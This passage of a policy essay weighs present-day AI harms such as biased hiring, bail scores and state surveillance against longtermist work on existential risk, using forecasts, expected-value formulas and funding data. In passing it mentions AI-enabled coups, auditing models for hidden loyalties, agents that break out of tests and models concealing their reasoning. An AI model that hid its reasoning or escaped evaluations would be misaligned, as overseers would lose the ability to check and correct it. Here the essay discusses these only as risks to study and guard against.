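A hiring program that rejects qualified women does serious harm, but it is unlikely to determine who controls the most capable AI. Advanced AI could also end the problem by doing the jobs itself, since employers would then hire few people. The main way the harm could become permanent is through wealth. MacAskill mentions that if governments auctioned off star systems, the richest people at the time could buy a permanent advantage. A group that biased hiring had made poorer would then have a smaller share forever. Fixing the hiring software would prevent this only if the software caused a noticeable part of the wealth gap and governments distributed resources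 in this unusually harsh way.

The long-run case for working on state surveillance is much stronger. *Here Are The Pathways* lists enhanced surveillance among the ways an AI-enabled coup could lead to a totalitarian regime, and regulation against surveillance among the remedies. The weak step in the argument from China was the inference from fewer protests to a government that never falls. Escape velocity makes that step much smaller, because the government only has to survive until it can build a better means of control than cameras. It might need surveillance only for those first ten or twenty years, since a ruler with designed citizens could eventually do without it.

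Some restrictions on surveillance may not improve the long-run future. MacAskill expects governments to want more surveillance during very fast technological change, partly to stop people from making biological weapons. A ban might protect a country from its own leaders but leave it more exposed to terrorists. A law that allows some monitoring under court oversight seems safer than either a ban or unrestricted surveillance, provided the courts stay independent.

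Control of AI by a few firms passes the test most directly, because the dominant power after the transition could be a company. Even someone sure of the issue's long-run importance could be unsure which policy to support. Splitting a leading firm into three would give each part less power, but the three might compete harder and take more risks with safety. Combining all developers into one public project would reduce racing but create the concentration of power that MacAskill fears. Requiring outside audits of the leading systems for hidden loyalties looks better than either option, because audits are useful however many firms there are. *Here Are The Pathways* includes them among its remedies.

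It is harder to tell whether the values trained into assistants would last. Companies replace their models often, so how a particular assistant behaved in 2026 may have no effect on the systems of 2035. The written rules that companies train assistants to follow could last longer, and so could users' expectations. If a president orders an AI system to do something the constitution forbids, whether it obeys could determine whether he stays in power illegally. The first rules for such cases may come from documents that companies are now writing for chatbots. Later models may also inherit values without anyone intending it, through the loop between models and users that Qiu and colleagues describe.

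Whoever owns an AI system can usually retrain it, though. A rule that an assistant must refuse to help with a coup won't help prevent one if the plotters can remove the rule, so it would need to be enforced by a law or an outside check. The effect of work on assistants' values therefore depends on who controls the AI firms and what the law requires of them.

Bail scores belong in the same category as hiring systems. They could rank higher only if a dispute about them led to a broader rule, such as a right to have a human review any machine's decision about one's freedom. Such a rule would limit what a government could do with AI police.

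### If the transition comes in 2030, or in 2060

The best-known forecasts of an early transition come from Daniel Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project. They concern the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. According to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026 the group reported that its forecasts had shortened slightly again.

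One of its methods is simple enough to do by hand. It starts from how many times faster engineers at the leading companies work because of AI, and assumes that this figure minus one keeps doubling at a steady rate. The time until the automated coder is then

$$T = d \,\log_2\!\left(\frac{u_1 - 1}{u_0 - 1}\right)$$

where:

- $d$ is the doubling time, for which Kokotajlo's median is 5 months;
- $u_0$ is the present speed-up, which he puts at 2 times;
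- $u_1$ is the speed-up at which AI counts as an automated coder, which he puts at 20 times.

These numbers give about 21 months, or May 2028 counting from August 2026. The present speed-up is the least reliable of them. A METR study found values as low as 1.04, though METR thought its results were too low because of who had agreed to take part. Using 1.04 instead of 2 gives about 44 months, or spring 2030. Keeping 2 but halving the growth rate also gives early 2030.

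Methods based on AI companies' revenue and on the length of tasks that AI can complete gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo finds somewhat encouraging. But the forecasters chose the inputs by judgement, and they say they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Kokotajlo's colleague Brendan Halstead thought the combined model was too confident. His own probabilities were 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, which leaves a 20% chance that it happens later or never.

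All of these forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowing it down. After an automated coder arrives, it might also take months or many years to develop an AI that matches top experts at nearly all intellectual work. A transition around 2030 is therefore a serious possibility but far from certain. The 2025 Metaculus forecasts gave a 23% chance that general AI would arrive after 2045 or not at all.

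If the transition to advanced AI came in 2030, there would hardly be time for new laws. The EU's AI Act took 40 months from proposal to entry into force. At that pace, a law proposed in October 2026 would come into force in February 2030. The outcome would depend mostly on things that already exist or can be produced quickly, such as the surveillance systems police have installed, the firms that now lead in AI, and the rules their models follow, which a company can rewrite in weeks. A fairer hiring system would help applicants for three or four years, after which AI might fix what was left of the problem or eliminate most hiring.

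If the transition to advanced AI comes in 2060, today's leading firms may no longer lead, and nobody will be using the assistants of 2026. Work on either would matter mainly through laws and institutions that outlasted them. A law restricting police use of facial recognition would be more likely to have a lasting effect. If it lasted as well as the referendum measures, about 73% of its effect would remain after 34 years. It would also have had time to spread to other countries, or to fail visibly enough to prompt a better law.

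The long timeline also removes most of the reason to wait for advanced AI to fix hiring systems. Thirty-four years is most of a working life, so people who couldn't get a job because of a faulty program in 2026 would be retiring by the time the better system arrived.

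## How the two kinds of work compare for the same effort

Even if a campaign against police surveillance has lasting effects, a longtermist can argue that direct work on existential risk does more good for the same money. The size of the future doesn't by itself show which work is better. Extinction would prevent trillions of future lives, but a permanent improvement to society would benefit those same trillions.

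### One budget spent two ways

Suppose a donor has $30 million to spend either on reducing the risk of human extinction or on a present-day project that might permanently improve society. The two have the same expected value when

$$\delta \times V \times T = q \times b \times T$$

where:

- $\delta$ is how much the money would lower the chance of extinction;
- $V$ is the value of civilisation per year;
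- $T$ is the number of years civilisation lasts if it avoids extinction;
- $q$ is the chance that the present-day project makes a permanent improvement;
- $b$ is the value that this improvement adds each year.

$T$ is on both sides, so it cancels. As a purely illustrative example, let $V$ be 1, $\delta$ one in a million and $b$ 0.001, which is roughly the value of making life 10% better for 80 million of the world's eight billion people. The two projects then tie if $q$ is 1 in 1,000. If the donor thinks the present-day project has a better chance than that of making such an improvement permanent, it does more expected good, whether civilisation lasts a thousand years or a billion.

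But $T$ cancels only if the improvement lasts as long as civilisation does. If the improvement lasts 10,000 years and civilisation lasts a million, the project needs a 1-in-10 chance of success to tie. If civilisation instead lasts 100 million years, even certain success isn't enough.

The improvement also has to grow with civilisation. If people settle other stars and $V$ becomes a thousand times larger, a good law that applies only on Earth will be a thousand times less important by comparison. Better values that the settlers take with them would keep their share. (The improvement is also lost if humanity dies out anyway, but this matters less. A 10% chance of extinction would only move the tie to 1 in 900.)

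### If another civilisation replaced ours

MacAskill's Forethought essay gives a reason to value preventing extinction less, which is that another civilisation might replace ours. If humans die out but most other mammals survive, he thinks it more likely than not that another species will eventually build a civilisation on Earth. If none does, he puts the chance that aliens will eventually settle our part of space at around 50%. If both chances are one half, there is only a one-in-four chance that nobody replaces us. If the replacements were as good as we are, preventing extinction would then be worth 75% less, the figure MacAskill gives as an example. The point at which the two kinds of work tie would move from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 4,000.

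This adjustment depends on a long future, because a new intelligent species might take hundreds of millions of years to evolve. Someone who expects humanity to last only another million years can mostly ignore the adjustment. The new species might also be worse than us. If it were half as good, the two kinds of work would tie at 1 in 1,600.

An AI takeover is a different case, because the AI would probably build a civilisation of its own. Preventing a takeover is therefore worth only the difference between a future that humans control and one that AI controls. Most people, including most longtermists, would expect the AI's future to be worse, which is a prediction about the quality of a distant civilisation. MacAskill points out that a sceptic who thinks such predictions are hopeless can't make an exception for this one. A longtermist who expects the AI's future to be worse can't dismiss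 a law against mass surveillance on the grounds that nobody can tell good distant futures from bad ones. She can still argue that the difference between human and AI futures is much larger or easier to predict.

### How much the inputs vary

Scott Alexander guessed that $30 million could reduce AI risk by well over one in a million, but Tarsney's cautious rate for pandemic research implies only about 6 in 10 trillion. These figures differ by a factor of more than a million. The table shows the chance of permanent success that each of three $30 million projects would need to tie at each rate. The projects' benefits are illustrative.

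| Permanent result | $b$ | Tie if $\delta$ is 1 in a million | Tie if $\delta$ is 6 in 10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fairer bail score spares 380 people a month in jail every year | 4 in a billion | Cannot tie | 1 in 6,600 |
| 80 million people avoid a police state that makes life 10% worse | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1.7 billion |
| The world avoids a dictatorship that halves the value of life | 0.5 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 830 billion |

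The bail score can't tie in the third column because its benefit is so small that even certain, permanent success would be worth less than the reduction in extinction risk. Repairing a score would presumably cost much less than $30 million. But even if it cost $300,000, it would do less good than spending the same sum on extinction risk, assuming that sum bought a hundredth of the reduction.

Preventing a world dictatorship does much better, but a permanent dictatorship that bad might itself count as an existential catastrophe. The larger the possible harm from a present-day issue, the less difference there is between the two kinds of work.

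There is no good way to choose between the two columns, and $q$ is as uncertain as $\delta$. Either kind of work could also do lasting harm. AlgorithmWatch objects that the mathematics in calculations like these hides ignorance, and that their apparent clarity appeals to powerful decision-makers. That is a fair criticism of anyone who quotes "1 in 1,000" as a finding. The formula is more useful for showing where people disagree. Two people who agree about surveillance may still disagree about the donation because one thinks $30 million can reduce the risk of extinction and the other doesn't.

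A single project can contribute to both sides of the formula. If the present-day project also lowered extinction risk by one in two million, perhaps because the work carried over to advanced AI, the point at which the two projects tie would move from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Greaves and Tarsney give better education as an example of an indirect benefit. It could produce voters who demand better policies on pandemics and nuclear weapons, and train some of the scientists and officials who will manage those risks.

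### More money and falling returns

The value of another $30 million also depends on how much others are already spending. Greaves and Tarsney note that the standard argument for longtermism relies on estimates of what extra money achieves at about the present level of spending. Those estimates don't show how quickly the returns would fall if spending rose, and spending on AI safety rose sharply in 2026.

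Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what the main philanthropic funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest, with $409 million in 2025 and an expected $1 billion in 2026. The list totals about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals are rough because many entries are best guesses, some money appears twice, and Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general. One funder that expects to give $100 million in 2026 has no figure for 2025.

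If each doubling of spending reduces risk by the same amount, an extra dollar would do less than a third as much good at the 2026 level of spending as at the 2025 level, and the tie would move from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 3,200. Money also seems to be becoming easier to find than organisations able to spend it. In September 2026 Coefficient called for founders to start new AI safety organisations, with funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

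Much more money could follow. PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate of $37 billion to $100 billion a year in potential philanthropic spending, and asks how much of it could reach AI safety and how much the field could use well. If a tenth of the lower figure reached the field, spending would double again from its 2026 level. But returns don't have to fall as spending grows. Researchers can now study agents that break out of tests, which may make an extra dollar more useful than when the danger was hypothetical.

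The best comparable figure for present-day issues comes from Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations that support the arts, labour, democracy, education and security. The foundations pledged $500 million over five years, or an average of $100 million a year (Mellon Foundation, *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, 2025). The money has been slow to arrive. The coalition announced its first $18.1 million in grants in May 2026, including $500,000 each for twelve organisations (Griffin, *Humanity AI's First $18M*, 2026).

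On these figures, AI safety gets about 18 times as much philanthropic money per year as Humanity AI plans to spend. This ratio doesn't measure how neglected present-day issues are, because both figures leave out other spending. Humanity AI is only one coalition, and its members make other grants. Universities also study bias and privacy, governments enforce the relevant laws, and companies pay to comply with them. On the safety side, Manifund's list leaves out what the companies that build AI spend themselves.

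The categories also overlap. The OpenAI Foundation, which Manifund expects to give $250 million in 2026, includes the effects of AI on young people in its work on "AI resilience", alongside biological threats and model safety. A donor who wants to know what is neglected would learn more by asking about a particular problem than about a whole category. For example, a company has a strong reason to fix a fault that loses it customers, but much less reason to fix a recommendation system that keeps people watching and makes them miserable.

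### Surprising and suspicious convergence

The phrase "surprising and suspicious convergence", which Greaves and MacAskill apply to malaria nets, comes from Gregory Lewis, a doctor who has written about how effective altruists reason. He imagines a man called Oliver, who argues that giving to the opera is the best way to support the arts. When a friend says she cares mainly about human welfare, Oliver replies that the opera is best for that too. He could be right, but that would be quite a coincidence, and it seems more likely that he argues for the opera because he loves it.

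Even when two goals are positively correlated, the best project for one may not be the best for the other. Fast runners tend to throw well, but the world's best sprinter is not the best discus thrower. If two goals are unrelated, the best of 1,000 projects for one has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being the best for the other. A positive correlation raises that chance, but usually not by enough to make it likely.

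Someone who has spent ten years on biased bail scores may become convinced that the far future matters most, and then conclude that working on bail scores is the best way to improve it. Lewis would ask why such a large change of mind had not changed her work. If she took the long-run future seriously, one would at least expect her to choose differently among present-day issues, perhaps moving from bail scores to police surveillance.

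The warning doesn't apply to weaker claims. Lewis expects that what is best for one goal will often be fairly good for another. So a defender of present-day work can say that it has some lasting value without raising suspicion. Her claim becomes suspect only if she says that nothing else would do more for the long-run future.

Even the stronger claim can be reasonable if one fact explains both benefits. In reply to Lewis, a commenter argued that vegan food can be better for both animals and the environment because animals use much of their feed to move about and stay alive. Surveillance may be similar. If the danger comes from unaccountable governments, a law that restrains them could protect protesters now and make permanent dictatorship less likely later. Such a shared cause is much harder to find for bail scores.

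Convergence is also less surprising when there are few options. A civil rights lawyer with no technical training may be choosing among only five jobs, and one of them could easily be best both for present-day issues and for the long run.

People who work on advanced AI can make the same mistake. Lewis couldn't think of good examples among causes that concern the far future, and he admitted this might reflect his own bias. An obvious candidate now is an AI company's claim that building the most capable model is also the best way to make AI safe. Alexander's argument that work on AI risk is cost-effective even for people now alive is another convergence, but it is less suspicious because extinction would harm both present and future people.

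Suspecting someone of bias is only a reason to check their arguments. Lewis says a biased person may still be right, and he advises people to keep discussing the arguments instead of trading accusations.

### Whether one worry displaces the other

A donor has to choose between the two kinds of work, but society as a whole may not have to. Critics of longtermism often assume that society must choose. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in which *Nature* told people to stop talking about AI doomsday when AI poses risks today.

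Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments on 10,800 people in 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States. Some people read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone.

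People then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely each harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The catastrophic headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows the effect of the same headlines on ratings of immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values because they were testing many hypotheses.

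| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

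Only one of these changes is negative, whereas most should be if talk of catastrophe distracted people. That one just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it disappeared in the larger third experiment. People in every group of that experiment also rated immediate harms above existential ones for both capability and likelihood, but rated the two about equally for impact.

The paper's title slightly overstates the findings. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of distraction, but the figures for their third experiment don't rule out a fall of up to about 0.2 points in perceived impact. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far in treating the study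 as proof that the distraction claim is false.

Participants also rated the dangers without having to choose between them. They could give every harm a ten, but an editor has only one front page and a parliament has limited time. The experiments measured opinions just after people had read five headlines, so they don't show what years of such coverage would do. They also didn't test whether funders redirect their money or legislators their time.

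There is some evidence that the two worries can reinforce each other. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not mobilised the public for long, and that people become more concerned about AI when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of them work for organisations that campaign or advise on such issues, so they have an interest in finding messages that work. If they are right, present-day harms may be the best way to win public support for governing AI. But voters who want chatbots kept away from teenagers may not support limits on training the next model.

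### Money, legislators and careers

The funding figures show little sign that AI safety has taken money from present-day issues. The July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* observed that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the large funders had long been in the field, and that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from newly convinced donors. Most of the increase in safety funding therefore came from people who were already worried about advanced AI. Pledges for present-day issues grew too. Ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million in November 2023, and Humanity AI later promised $500 million for similar purposes.

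This doesn't rule out that Humanity AI would have raised more if nobody had mentioned extinction. But a foundation that has always funded civil rights would probably never have funded alignment research. Coefficient funds about a dozen causes, so its AI safety grants may compete more with its global health work than with anyone's work on bias.

The evidence on governments is mixed. In October 2023, five months after leading scientists and executives signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI, President Biden issued an executive order that covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the most capable models. A few days later, Britain held an AI summit where three of the four discussions of risk related to existential risk. The organisers said that existing national and international processes were better suited to problems such as bias. That may be true, but time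 that ministers spend at a two-day summit on catastrophic risk is still time away from other issues, such as bail reform.

Competition between the two kinds of work is hardest to avoid in a person's own career. A machine learning researcher who spends the next five years testing whether models conceal their reasoning can't spend those years auditing hiring software, even if the two fields cooperate. She has to compare what she would add to each, which depends partly on who would do the work if she didn't.
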